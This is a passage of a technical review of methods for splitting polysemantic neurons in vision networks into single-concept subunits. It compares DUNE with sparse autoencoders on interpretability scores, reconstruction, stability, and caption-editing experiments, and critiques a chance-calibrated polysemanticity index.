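At 0.5, the clock photograph activates both subunits equally. At 0.9, the clock subunit takes all of the first input, and the cauliflower photograph activates the clock subunit twice as strongly as it does the cauliflower subunit. A virtual split wouldn't have this problem, because it compares an image's whole contribution vector with the cluster centres, while a subunit's weight for a given input is the same for every image.

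DUNE chooses the margin separately for each unit by trying 20 values from 0.05 to 1. For each value, it builds the subunits and measures how much more strongly each one activates on its own cluster than the other subunits do. It keeps the value with the largest average difference. The average can be high even when the difference is low for one cluster, as it is for the cauliflowers here at 0.9.

### Three ways to score the subunits

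Bağcı and colleagues use three measures of how close a unit is to having a single concept. The C-Score measures how similar the unit's 100 strongest images are to one another. For each image, it takes the original layer's activation vector at the position where the unit peaks. If s_ij is the cosine similarity between the vectors of images i and j, and a_i is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

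C = Σ a_i a_j s_ij / Σ a_i a_j,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose two clocks have a similarity of 0.9 and a cauliflower has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. If all three activate the unit fully, the score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.37. If the cauliflower's activation is only half as strong, the score rises to 0.5.

The C-Score has two weaknesses. It measures similarity using the network itself, so it can give a high score to images that the network represents similarly but that look different to people. It also uses a unit's top 100 images from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50 images per class, so even if a unit responds to just one class, at least half of its top 100 must come from other classes.

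SIM@1 measures how well one named concept predicts a unit's activations, not just on the images that activate it most strongly. Bağcı and colleagues use a model that matches images with text to estimate how strongly each concept is present, then choose the concept that best explains the unit's activations. On new images, a larger model of the same family estimates the chosen concept's presence, and they predict the unit's activation from that estimate. SIM@1 is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. They report both scores as percentages, averaged over units.

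For the third measure, three models that accept images and text act as judges. Each judge compares two grids, one from each method, and picks the one that shows a clearer concept. Each grid contains the nine images that most strongly activate one unit. Every comparison is run twice, with the grids swapped the second time in case position affects the choice, and the majority decides. With 12 methods, each judge made 19,800 decisions. The two units needn't represent the same concept, so the judges compare typical units from two methods rather than two attempts to isolate the same concept.

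### Results for DINOv2

The main experiments split the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer trained without labels. The layer has 768 units, each with 3,072 inputs, and DUNE split them into about eight times as many subunits. Bağcı and colleagues compared the subunits with seven types of sparse autoencoder of the same size and with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input.

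On average, the subunits were much closer to representing a single concept than the original units. The C-Score rose from 36.2 to 64.85 and SIM@1 from 10.49 to 34.09. The Archetypal sparse autoencoder, which is designed to learn similar features each time it is trained, had the best competing SIM@1, at 33.01. DUNE's score had a standard deviation of 0.85 across three samples of tokens, so its lead is small.

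A SIM@1 of 34.09 is still low. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, which means that the named concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a subunit's activation. Part of the shortfall may come from the models that estimate the concepts, or from concepts without a good name. But a correlation this low is also consistent with many subunits having strongest images that look alike and weaker responses that are mixed.

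The next table gives the other results. Reconstruction is the share of the variation in the layer's activations that the decomposition preserves (R²), and accuracy is how often a classifier predicts the correct ImageNet class from the reconstructed activations.

| Method | C-Score | Comparisons won with the judges (%) | Accuracy (%) | Reconstruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 42.8 | 84.3 | 100 |
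| DUNE | 64.9 | 66.9 | 84.3 | 100 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 55.8 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 50.6 | 52.7 | 82.1 | 89.2 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 52.1 | 49.2 | 82.1 | 88.7 |
| TopK autoencoder | 47.6 | 47.4 | 82.2 | 88.6 |
| Standard autoencoder | 19.3 | 35.3 | 77.6 | 47.8 |
| Transcoder | 50.4 | 33.7 | 79.6 | 83.1 |
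| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.6 | 27.3 | 84.3 | 99.97 |

The judges ranked DUNE second, behind semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF), which won 78.1% of its comparisons. Semi-NMF describes each activation vector as a sum of learned patterns. The patterns may contain negative numbers, but the method can only add them. DUNE came first in Bağcı and colleagues' original comparison, which didn't include Semi-NMF.

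DUNE's accuracy was 84.29%, against a reported 84.3% for the original network, and the difference is probably only rounding. Principal component analysis with all 768 components also recovers the layer exactly, and it had the same accuracy as DUNE. But its C-Score was only 23.4, lower than that of the original units, so exact recovery alone doesn't make units easier to interpret.

Most of the sparse autoencoders lost between 1.4 and 3 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard one lost almost 7. However, their task was harder because Bağcı and colleagues set most of them to use about 20 active features per token. DUNE has no such limit. It reconstructs the layer perfectly because it keeps all of its roughly 6,100 subunits, nearly all of which can be non-zero at once. Its 20 most active subunits alone would also give an incomplete account of the layer, and these results don't measure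 how much would be missing.

The weakest autoencoders may not represent their types fairly. Bağcı and colleagues chose the settings for each type by weighting reconstruction and sparsity equally, without checking how interpretable the features were. That could favour an extreme setting, which may be why the JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructs almost everything but scores below the original units, while the standard one loses half the information.

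### A supervised network and other models

The second main experiment used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained with labels. DUNE won 79.1% of its judged comparisons, more than any other method, and raised the C-Score from 36.42 to 71.05. Semi-NMF won only 46.6% and fell to eighth place, so its success on DINOv2 doesn't seem to generalize. DUNE also raised SIM@1 from 11.31 to 42.90. The Archetypal autoencoder averaged 45.11, but with a standard deviation of 7.89 between samples, so it is unclear which of the two methods scores higher.

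Exact recovery made little difference to this network's accuracy. DUNE matched the original 85.1%, and every sparse autoencoder reached at least 84.88%, even though the Archetypal one kept only 79.8% of the variation. Training on labels probably made the classes in the last layer easy to separate even after a rough reconstruction. The missing 20% of the variation might matter more for other uses of the layer.

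Bağcı and colleagues then tested DUNE and the four strongest autoencoders on other layers and models. The judges ranked DUNE first in two earlier layers of DINOv2-B/14 and in the smaller DINOv2-S, but third in the larger DINOv2-L. It came second in SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text.

DUNE did worst in ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the study. The judges placed it fourth, and its SIM@1 was 18.53, hardly better than the original units' 18.2. The Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 32.97. One concept predicted the original units somewhat better in this network than in the transformers, so DUNE may have had less to gain. But that doesn't explain why the autoencoders improved so much more. The result is awkward because PURE and the method of Hesse and colleagues both used convolutional networks. A test on ResNet-50 would help show whether the result is specific to this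 network or layer, as it may be.

### How many subunits?

HDBSCAN finds a different number of clusters for each unit. In the last layer of DINOv2-B/14, for example, it found eight clusters for neuron 31 but only one for neuron 37, so DUNE split neuron 31 and left neuron 37 unchanged. K-means with k = 2 would have split neuron 37 too.

But the number of clusters also depends heavily on the settings. To make the comparison with autoencoders fair, Bağcı and colleagues adjusted DUNE's settings until the expansion factor, the number of subunits divided by the number of original units, was about right. The same layer gave these results:

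| Strongest tokens kept | Minimum cluster size | Expansion factor | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 3.96 | 62.7 | 28.6 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.41 | 66.8 | 36.2 |

With 60,000 tokens, DUNE split 673 of the 768 units. The averages of four, eight and eleven concepts per unit can't all be correct, so a cluster count is better read as the level of detail one asked for.

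The comparison with autoencoders also depends on the number of units. At an expansion factor of 4, the Archetypal autoencoder's SIM@1 was 40.40, well above DUNE's 28.6. The two were nearly tied at 8. At 16, the autoencoder's score was 26.09, well below the 36.2 that DUNE reached with an expansion factor of 11.41.

Bağcı and colleagues also varied HDBSCAN's settings one at a time, starting from the version with 60,000 tokens, and concluded that DUNE is robust. The C-Score never fell below 54, far above the 34.5 for a random division of the weights. But the default settings gave the best C-Score and the worst SIM@1 of all those they tried. For example, reducing the minimum cluster size to 100 lowered the C-Score from 62.7 to 58.0 and raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 35.6. Compressing the contribution vectors before clustering gave the highest SIM@1, 39.2, and the lowest C-Score, 54.2. Smaller clusters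 may be better if a single concept should explain all of a subunit's responses to images, not only the strongest ones.

The margin matters less. In the same version of the layer, the automatic search chose values across the whole range, including ρ = 1 for 88 units, but using one value for every unit worked about as well. Every fixed margin from 0.05 to 0.95 gave a C-Score between 61.9 and 64.5. The automatic search gave 62.7, with a SIM@1 about one point higher. At 0.05, a cluster or group of clusters gets exclusive use of an input only if its scores are more than 20 times those of the others. The subunits still separate well under this strict rule, so much of the separation probably comes from inputs that some clusters hardly use.

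Only ρ = 1 substantially reduced the C-Score when applied to every unit, lowering it to 50.1. At that value, a shared input goes entirely to the cluster where it scores higher, even if the scores are 0.163 and 0.162.

### Stability and cost

Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, so two training runs on the same data can produce different features. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on identical data, paired the most similar features from different runs and averaged their cosine similarity. DUNE reached 91.66%. In the original version of the comparison, DUNE reached 93.34% and the Archetypal autoencoder came next with 86.85%, while BatchTopK had 58.93% and the standard sparse autoencoder 13.32%.

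DUNE has no random starting point, but its results still vary because of small numerical differences when HDBSCAN runs on a graphics processor. These differences must occasionally change which vectors form a cluster, and so which subunits exist. The test doesn't cover a change of images, which would probably affect the clusters more.

Splitting the last layer of DINOv2-B/14 took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 GPU, or about two minutes per unit. DUNE handles each unit separately, so most of the work could run in parallel. Bağcı and colleagues describe their program as unoptimised, and keeping fewer tokens would also save time.

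In the first round of measurements, the split network took about 15% more time and 15% more memory to run than the original. The autoencoders took a similar amount of time, except for the slower Matching Pursuit type, but needed at least 11 times the original network's memory. They rebuild the layer by multiplying their features by a second large table of weights, whereas DUNE only adds up each unit's subunits.

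### Where DUNE doesn't apply, and what it leaves behind

DUNE works only on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, whose filters cover a single position. That covers the layer that Hesse and colleagues split in ResNet-50 and half of what a transformer does, but not attention, which moves information between tokens. In attention, the weights on other tokens change with the input, so there is no fixed weight to divide. Bağcı and colleagues have tried DUNE on linear layers in two small language models, but they leave attention to future work.

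The subunits can also be harder to interpret than their strongest images suggest. Many features of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero on a given input and can be ignored. A DUNE subunit is a plain weighted sum with no threshold, so it nearly always has some value, which may be negative. If the inhibiting pattern in the four-input example has an activation of 3 on the clock photograph, the clock subunit is at 5 and the cauliflower subunit at −1. The −1 is half of an inhibition that the unit applies to both concepts, and doesn't mean that the image contains the opposite of a cauliflower. Replacing negative values with zero would make the subunits easier to interpret, but their sum would then be 5 instead of the correct 4. For the same reason, the network has to add the subunits before applying any nonlinear function.

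DUNE splits each unit independently, so subunits from several units may respond to the same concept. Six thousand subunits therefore represent fewer than six thousand concepts, and suppressing dogs in a model's captions requires finding and changing many dog subunits at once. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing duplicates by finding subunits with highly correlated activations. But each duplicate is part of the sum for its own unit, so deleting it would change that unit's value. One could replace it with a scaled copy of a similar subunit, but the recovery would then be exact only if the two were perfectly correlated.

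## What the rest of the network keeps and loses

A virtual split leaves the rest of the network intact, but it adds nothing new to edit. Dreyer and colleagues mention model correction (repairing a trained network by changing its internals) as a future use for their virtual neurons. Correction requires a part that can be switched off, and only an explicit split creates one.

### Adding the parts before the nonlinear function

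An explicit split preserves the original unit only if the network adds the subunits together before it applies the next nonlinear function. Suppose the four-input unit receives input activations of (3, 0, 0, 4) from an image that contains digits and a strong inhibiting pattern, but no florets or shared texture. The unit's pre-activation is 6 − 4 = 2. DUNE gives each subunit half the weight on the inhibiting pattern, so the clock subunit is at 6 − 2 = 4 and the cauliflower subunit is at −2. Their sum is 2, the same as the original pre-activation. If the network applied a ReLU to each subunit first, the −2 would become 0 and the total would be 4, twice the correct value.

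For any two numbers x and y, ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) is at least ReLU(x + y), and the two sides are equal unless x and y have opposite signs. Rectifying the subunits before adding them can therefore raise the unit's output but never lower it. If the inhibiting pattern's activation rose to 8, the subunits would be at 2 and −4. They sum to −2, so the original unit would output 0, but with early rectification it would output 2.

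Both explicit methods avoid this. Hesse and colleagues put their three channels in a new layer with no nonlinear function of its own. In DINOv2, DUNE splits the second of a transformer MLP's two linear layers, which has no nonlinear function directly after it. The network adds up each unit's subunits, which restores the layer's original size, and then continues as before. The first linear layer does have a nonlinear function after it, so it would matter there whether the subunits were added before or after that function.

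### Any division of the weights is exact

Exact recovery sounds like strong evidence that a method has found the right parts, but it follows from simple arithmetic. Let w be the unit's list of incoming weights and b its bias. Divide them in any way into K lists v_1, …, v_K that add up to w, and K biases β_1, …, β_K that add up to b. For any list q of earlier activations, the subunits then add up to

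(v_1·q + β_1) + … + (v_K·q + β_K) = (v_1 + … + v_K)·q + (β_1 + … + β_K) = w·q + b,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products. The right-hand side is the original pre-activation. The proof doesn't involve concepts or clusters at any point, so it holds equally well for a useless division.

For example, one could split the four-input unit's weights (2, 2, 1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, −1). The clock photograph, with activations of (3, 0, 1, 1), and the cauliflower photograph, with (0, 3, 1, 1), both give these subunits values of 4 and 2. These add up to the unit's value of 6 on both photographs, but neither subunit distinguishes clocks from cauliflowers.

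A real unit can be divided exactly in an enormous number of ways. With 3,072 inputs and eight subunits, one can freely choose seven of the eight weights for each input, or 21,504 numbers in all, and the last weight is the remainder. Bağcı and colleagues used a random division of this kind as a control. It recovered the layer as well as DUNE did, but its C-Score was slightly below that of the original units. The perfect reconstruction score in their tables therefore guarantees that the split hasn't changed the network, but it isn't evidence that the subunits match concepts.

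A method needs a further criterion to choose among the exact divisions. DUNE uses the clusters of contribution vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues instead learn rotations that break a language-model neuron's weights into components.

### One number and one set of outgoing weights

Adding up the subunits also means the next layer still receives a single number from the unit. A later unit with weight u on the original unit receives u times the sum of the subunits, so each subunit in effect has the same outgoing weight u. The split separates what drives the unit, but not how the network uses its concepts afterwards.

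Suppose a unit in the next layer detects vegetables, with a weight of 1 on the four-input unit and −2 on the clock-hands unit. The four-input unit outputs 6 for both clocks and cauliflowers, while the clock-hands unit, as in the earlier example, outputs 3 for clocks and 0 for cauliflowers. The vegetable detector therefore gets 6 − 2 × 3 = 0 from a clock and 6 from a cauliflower, because the clock-hands unit cancels the clock response. Someone who looked only at the split would see a clock subunit with a positive weight into the vegetable detector, and could wrongly conclude that clocks activate it.

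Giving the subunits different outgoing weights would change what the network computes. Suppose the vegetable detector had a weight of u_1 on the clock subunit and u_2 on the cauliflower subunit. For the clock photograph, the subunits have activations of 6 and 0, so they would contribute 6u_1 to the detector. The original unit contributed 6u, so u_1 must equal u. The cauliflower photograph similarly requires u_2 = u. Exact recovery therefore requires the subunits to share the same outgoing weights, and a better clustering wouldn't change that.

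After its last block, ResNet-50 averages each channel over the image, and the classifier multiplies the average by one weight for each class. Channel 1660 counted as relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, so its weights for both classes are presumably positive. If so, the channel also raises the cauliflower score when the photograph shows a clock, and other channels have to outweigh that effect. After the split, the clock copy still adds to the cauliflower score at the same rate as the original channel did.

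A sparse autoencoder feature, by contrast, adds its own pattern to the whole layer when it is active, raising some units and lowering others. Two features that both involve the four-input unit can therefore affect later layers quite differently. Hesse and colleagues correctly object that autoencoders don't help explain individual neurons, but their own method explains only the input side of a neuron.

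### What bypasses the split layer

The chosen layer is also only one source of a unit's final value in the networks these methods split. ResNet-50 and vision transformers both have skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers and add it to those layers' output.

In a ResNet block, the value of channel c is

y_c = ReLU(F_c(x) + x_c),

where x_c is the channel's value on entering the block and F_c(x) is what the block's convolutions add. Splitting the last convolution divides F_c and leaves x_c whole. Suppose x_c is 2 on both clocks and cauliflowers, and F_c is 6 on both. The channel's value is 8, and the split accounts for only 6 of it. Deleting the part of F_c that responds to cauliflowers would still leave the channel at 2 or so on a cauliflower photograph.

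Dividing the last convolution can leave much of a channel untouched. ResNet-50's last stage has three blocks, each ending in a convolution that adds to the same 2,048 channels, and the first block has another convolution on its skip connection. Four convolutions therefore contribute to each channel in the final output, and the method divides only one of them. The others could be divided too, but a ReLU follows each block, and the parts would have to be recombined before each ReLU.

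In a transformer, skip connections add each layer's output to a running total for each token. DINOv2-B/14 has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so each coordinate of the final total is the sum of 25 terms, one from the patch's initial representation and one from each layer's output. When DUNE splits the last MLP layer, it divides only one of these terms. A dog in the image may also have raised the same coordinate through attention five layers earlier, and no subunit of the last layer would contain that contribution.

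None of this affects exact recovery, but it limits what one can conclude about the network's behaviour from the subunits, and what one can remove by deleting them.

### Deleting a subunit

The split is guaranteed to be exact only while all the subunits stay in place. On the image with activations of (3, 0, 0, 4), DUNE's subunits are at 4 and −2. Deleting the cauliflower subunit raises the unit from 2 to 4, although the image contains no cauliflower, because the deletion also removes half of the shared inhibition.

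In general, deleting a subunit changes the unit's value on each image by the subunit's value, so the unit stays the same only on images where the subunit's value is zero. Setting the subunit to its average value on images without cauliflowers, instead of to zero, would keep the unit's average value on those images the same, but its value on individual images would still change.

With the three-channel method, the clock copy is at 2 on the same image because it keeps the full inhibition, while the cauliflower copy and the residual are both at −4. Deleting only the cauliflower copy would leave 2 − (−4) = 6, three times the original value. Deleting the residual as well leaves 2, which is correct. This works on any image without florets, because the clock copy has all of the original unit's inputs except those for florets.

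Real channels show the same kind of shift. On average across the polysemantic channels that Hesse and colleagues tested, the copy for the absent class was below zero and the residual was close to zero, so deleting that copy would raise the channel's activation by up to about a fifth of its original value.

### Removing objects from captions

Bağcı and colleagues tested deletion in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They tried to remove one kind of object from the model's description of a photograph while keeping the others. The photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each of 37 kinds of object, they sampled 80 photographs that contained the object and whose original caption mentioned it. A second language model, used as the judge, couldn't find the object in five of these 2,960 captions, which left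 2,955 image-concept pairs.

To choose the subunits for cake, for instance, they asked the model "Is there a cake in the image?" They calculated each subunit's attribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient, with respect to that activation, of the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores. They took the smallest set of subunits that made up a chosen share of the total positive attribution, from 20% to 100%, and set each one to −s times the highest activation it reached on COCO images. Setting s to 0 switches a subunit off, and positive values of s push its activation below zero.

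The judge then checked whether the new caption still mentioned the object or a close synonym. Bağcı and colleagues also counted how many of the other objects named in the original caption remained. For each method, they tried 45 combinations of s and the attribution share, and scored each combination by multiplying its removal and retention rates. The table shows each method's best-scoring combination.

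| Units changed | s | Attribution share | Targets removed (%) | Other objects kept (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 0 | 100% | 69.14 | 56.25 | 38.89 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 0.5 | 20% | 52.86 | 60.43 | 31.94 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 20% | 47.48 | 64.03 | 30.40 |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 1 | 20% | 47.68 | 59.94 | 28.58 |
| Original units | 0.5 | 100% | 55.40 | 41.27 | 22.86 |
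| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.5 | 40% | 45.04 | 45.95 | 20.70 |

DUNE did best, though even its best setting lost almost half of the other objects. Removing more targets tends to lose more of the other objects, so it is fairer to compare methods at similar removal rates. With an attribution share of 80%, DUNE removed 54% of the targets and kept 67% of the other objects. At about the same removal rate, the best settings of the Matching Pursuit autoencoder and the original units kept about 7 and 26 percentage points less, respectively.

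DUNE does worse when almost every target must be removed. Its settings that removed between 78% and 81% of the targets kept only about 14% of the other objects. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept 34% at a removal rate of 79%, BatchTopK kept 29% at 86%, and Matching Pursuit kept 32% at 90%. Among settings that removed at least 90%, DUNE's best score was 8.0, below the original units' 8.6. The coarse steps in s may partly explain the gap. With every positively attributed subunit selected, moving s from 0 to 0.5 raised DUNE's removal rate from 69% to 98% but cut retention from 56% to under 4%, so a value in between might have done better.

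A very high removal rate doesn't show that only the target was removed, because a ruined caption doesn't mention the target either. At s = −5, the formula sets the selected subunits to five times their highest activation, which should strengthen the concept. But when all of DUNE's positively attributed subunits were selected, the judge found the target absent from 100% of the captions, and none of the other objects remained.

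Some of the more moderate removals replace one object with another. In Bağcı and colleagues' examples, suppressing the dog subunits turned a dog into a bird, and suppressing the train subunits turned a train into a tractor on a gravel path. A pizza became a flatbread but kept its green and red toppings. The scores count other objects only if the original caption named them, so the invented bird doesn't lower them. The model apparently still detects that something is there, and the edit changes which object it names.

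### Does the advantage come from better concepts?

Switching off all the positively attributed units (s = 0) had a much larger effect with DUNE than with the other methods. It removed about 19% of the targets for the original units and between 10% and 12% for the autoencoders. DUNE may isolate the concepts better, but part of the difference could come from the arithmetic of splitting.

All the subunits of a unit share its outgoing weights, so they also share its gradient at each position. Suppose the question is whether there is a clock, and the gradient for the four-input unit is 1. On the image with activations of (3, 0, 0, 4), the original unit's attribution is 2, and switching it off lowers the difference between "Yes" and "No" by about 2. The subunits' attributions are 4 and −2. The selection rule switches off only the positive one, which takes the unit from 2 to −2 and lowers the difference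 by about 4. The positive attributions of the subunits always add up to at least the positive attribution of the unit, by the same inequality that applied to the ReLU.

So at an attribution share of 100%, DUNE pushes against "Yes" more strongly than switching off the original units would, to a first approximation. A random division of the weights would do this too whenever its parts had opposite signs. The experiment doesn't include a random division, so it can't separate this effect from the benefit of finding the right concepts. The stronger push doesn't fully explain the result, because using larger values of s to bring the original units to a similar removal rate lost many more of the other objects, but a random division would be a better test than the original units.

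The shared gradient also limits how precisely the subunits can target a concept. If a clock and a cauliflower appeared at the same position, both subunits would be at 6 and have the same attribution, whichever object the question was about, so the method would switch off both. Objects at different positions can have different gradients, so this problem matters most where objects overlap, but it may explain why some of the other objects disappeared.

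Bağcı and colleagues also tested only photographs that contained the object to be removed, and they chose the subunits separately for each one. Someone who wanted a model never to mention dogs would have to suppress the dog subunits permanently, and the side effect that moved the example unit from 2 to 4 would then occur on photographs without dogs.

### Exact recovery or sparse features

Switching off a DUNE subunit nearly always changes something, because the subunit is rarely zero. Sparse features have an advantage in this respect. An autoencoder feature for cauliflowers, for example, should be exactly zero on most images without a cauliflower, so switching it off has no effect on those images.

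Sparsity makes the reconstruction imperfect. The caption experiment also measured this effect by passing the reconstruction through the model without changing any features. The captions kept 95% of the other objects with the Matching Pursuit autoencoder and 92% to 93% with BatchTopK and Matryoshka, but only 80% with the Archetypal one. DUNE and the original units each kept about 97%. They may fall short of 100% because tiny numerical differences can change which word the model picks.

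Exactness therefore explains much of the Archetypal autoencoder's poor result, but little of the difference between DUNE and Matching Pursuit. Those two differed in retention by only 2 percentage points before any edit, and by about 7 when each had removed just over half of the targets.

The size of a reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it matters, which depends on what the reconstruction leaves out. Bağcı and colleagues also applied DUNE to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, and measured how much each method changed the model's predictions for the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. In the sixteenth layer, it was zero for DUNE to the precision shown and 0.096 for the BatchTopK autoencoder, which is roughly equivalent to changing the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 70–30. The Matching Pursuit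 autoencoder preserved 95.9% of the layer's variation and had a divergence of 0.073. One published transcoder preserved 67.5% but had a lower divergence of 0.060.

An autoencoder doesn't have to lose this information during editing. One can compute how much an edit changes the reconstruction and add only that change to the original activations. This preserves whatever the features missed, and without an edit the network behaves exactly as before. The caption experiment used the plain reconstruction instead, which put the autoencoders at some disadvantage. Adding back what the reconstruction missed would reduce DUNE's advantage for editing. DUNE would still have an advantage for analysing a particular unit, because its subunits account for all of the unit's pre-activation, while the part the autoencoder missed would remain unexplained.

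## How to check that a new unit responds to one concept

Checking that a subunit responds to a single concept requires testing whether the inputs that activate it most share a concept, whether that concept reliably activates it, and whether the concept causes the activation. Neither exact recovery nor a successful edit shows that a subunit responds to only one concept.

The answers can differ. DUNE's clock subunit for the four-input unit has weights of 2 on digits, 0 on florets, 0.5 on the shared texture and −0.5 on the inhibiting pattern. In a collection where digits appear only on clocks, the images that activate it most strongly all show clocks. But a clock with hands and no digits, which activates the texture detector and the inhibiting pattern at 1 each, gives the subunit an activation of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so clocks don't reliably activate it. A house number that activates the digit detector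 at 3 gives the subunit an activation of 6, even though the image contains no clock. Digits cause the activation, so "clock" is the wrong name for the concept even though it fits all of the strongest images.

Much of the evidence so far concerns only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. This is true of O'Mahony and colleagues' test with people, Dreyer and colleagues' CLIP distances, and Foote's distances between contribution vectors. Hesse and colleagues did test whether a concept activates a unit, but only for the classes they had used to split it. Bağcı and colleagues used C-Score and model judges to test the images with the strongest activations, and SIM@1 to test whether one named concept predicts a unit's activation more generally.

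None of them changed a concept in a photograph and measured the effect on the unit. Images from activation maximization come closest, because they show which patterns are enough to raise the activation. Removing objects from captions instead tests how the subunits affect later parts of the network.

### Checks that favour a method

A check can favour a method if it uses the same data as the method. Dreyer and colleagues computed CLIP distances on the same 100 images that PURE had clustered. PURE can assign new images to its clusters, so they could have tested the next 100 images as well. Hesse and colleagues also measured their two copies only on the classes they had used to choose the deletions.

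A check can also measure similarity in the same space that the method uses for clustering, as C-Score does for the directions that Bağcı and colleagues made by clustering activations. A direction's activation is its dot product with an image's activation vector, so the images that activate it most strongly tend to lie close to it in that space. Suppose the 100 strongest images all have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the direction. If their vectors are each scaled to length one, the average of those vectors has a length of at least 0.9. The square of that length is the average similarity between the images, which is therefore at least 0.81, whatever the images show. This makes the directions' high C-Scores weak evidence that they match concepts.

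Using a separate model such as CLIP avoids this problem, but CLIP measures similarity in its own way. In ResNet-50, neuron 271 seems to respond to triangles, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so the neuron looks polysemantic by CLIP's distances, and a method that kept the triangles together would score worse than one that separated them. CLIP also seems to group the images for neuron 1032 by the objects they show, although the neuron responds to lines spreading out from a centre. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim is to separate things that look different or things that the network treats as different. CLIP is a better test of the first aim, and the network's own activations are a better test of the second.

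### The random split and the k-means variant

Bağcı and colleagues also changed parts of DUNE to find out which ones matter. All five versions below split the last layer of DINOv2-B/14 into about eight times as many units, and the last column ranks them only against each other.

| Version | C-Score | SIM@1 | Rank with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE: contributions, HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |
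| Contributions, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Activation directions, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Activation directions, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |

The random division ignores the contribution vectors, so it shows the effect of having more, smaller units alone. Compared with the original units, the random division left C-Score about the same and raised SIM@1 by only 3 points. DUNE raised SIM@1 by almost 24 points, so most of that gain must come from how it groups the inputs.

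The k-means version keeps the contribution vectors and DUNE's rule for dividing the weights, and changes only the clustering. HDBSCAN gives a much higher C-Score, but k-means scores slightly higher on SIM@1. So with HDBSCAN, the images that activate a subunit most strongly are more alike, but a single concept is no better at predicting the subunit's activation on other images. The comparison is imperfect because k-means presumably splits every unit into eight subunits, whereas HDBSCAN leaves some units whole and splits others into many.

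### An index that compares each unit with chance

One can evaluate a split by comparing it with a random division, and a single unit by comparing its clusters with what chance would produce. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (August 2025), Gupta and Kumar propose a score for the second comparison. They applied it to the channels in the last two stages of ResNet-50, using Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

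For each channel, one method cuts out the 50 image patches that activate it most, turns them into CLIP embeddings, clusters the embeddings with k-means, and then computes three scores.

The geometric score, S, measures how well the clusters separate. For each patch, let a be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The patch's silhouette is

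(b − a) / max(a, b).

A clock patch with an average distance of 0.2 from the other clock patches and 0.5 from the cauliflower patches has a silhouette of 0.6. Gupta and Kumar try two to five clusters, average the silhouettes for each number of clusters, and keep the number with the highest average.

The label score, Q, measures how well the clusters match the photographs' class labels. If y stands for the labels and l for the clusters, then

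Q = 2 I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l)),

where H measures how varied the labels or the clusters are and I measures how much one reveals about the other. Q is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one class and 0 if the two are unrelated.

The naming score, D, measures how clearly a single name fits each cluster. Gupta and Kumar compare the cluster's average embedding with 1,602 short texts, which put each class name and each of 67 general concepts into six wordings. They subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest and average the result over the clusters.

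These scores can be above zero by chance. Suppose all 50 patches come from different classes and k-means divides them into two groups of 25. Q is then 2 × 0.69 / (3.91 + 0.69), or about 0.30, and it would be the same for any other division into two groups of 25. To correct for chance, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster assignments 20 times and subtract the average shuffled score from the real one. They divide the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores and convert the result, t, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). A score at chance level, like the one in this example, becomes 0.5. They adjust S and D similarly, using other kinds of random data, and multiply the three converted scores to get the Polysemanticity Index. A channel at chance level on all three has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125.

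Gupta and Kumar say that their random comparison for S applies the same random rotation to all of a channel's embeddings. This leaves every distance between patches unchanged, so the clusters and silhouettes should stay the same, apart from the effect of k-means' random starting points. Every channel would then be at chance level on S. The reported results are very different, so the code presumably does something else. If it rotates each patch separately, it scatters the patches in all directions, and nearly any set of real photographs will look clustered by comparison. A stricter test would compare the patches with one random cloud of points that has the same overall spread, which is roughly what a single-concept unit's patches should look like.

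### What the index found

Gupta and Kumar measured how well the index distinguishes real channels from random data using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores higher than a randomly chosen random case. The index reached 0.987 for the last stage and 0.940 for the stage before, while S alone reached 1.000 and 0.960. These results establish that a channel's strongest patches have some structure, but not that they show two unrelated concepts. The D score adds little evidence of unrelated concepts because it never compares the clusters with one another. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would each get a high value.

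The index was also higher in the last stage than in the one before, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity increases with depth. However, Q and D are both higher for clusters that fit a class label or a familiar name. The high-scoring channels in the earlier stage responded to features such as fur, stripes and latticework, which occur in many classes. A channel that mixed fur with latticework could get a low index because neither is a class, so the increase may partly reflect how easy the concepts are to name.

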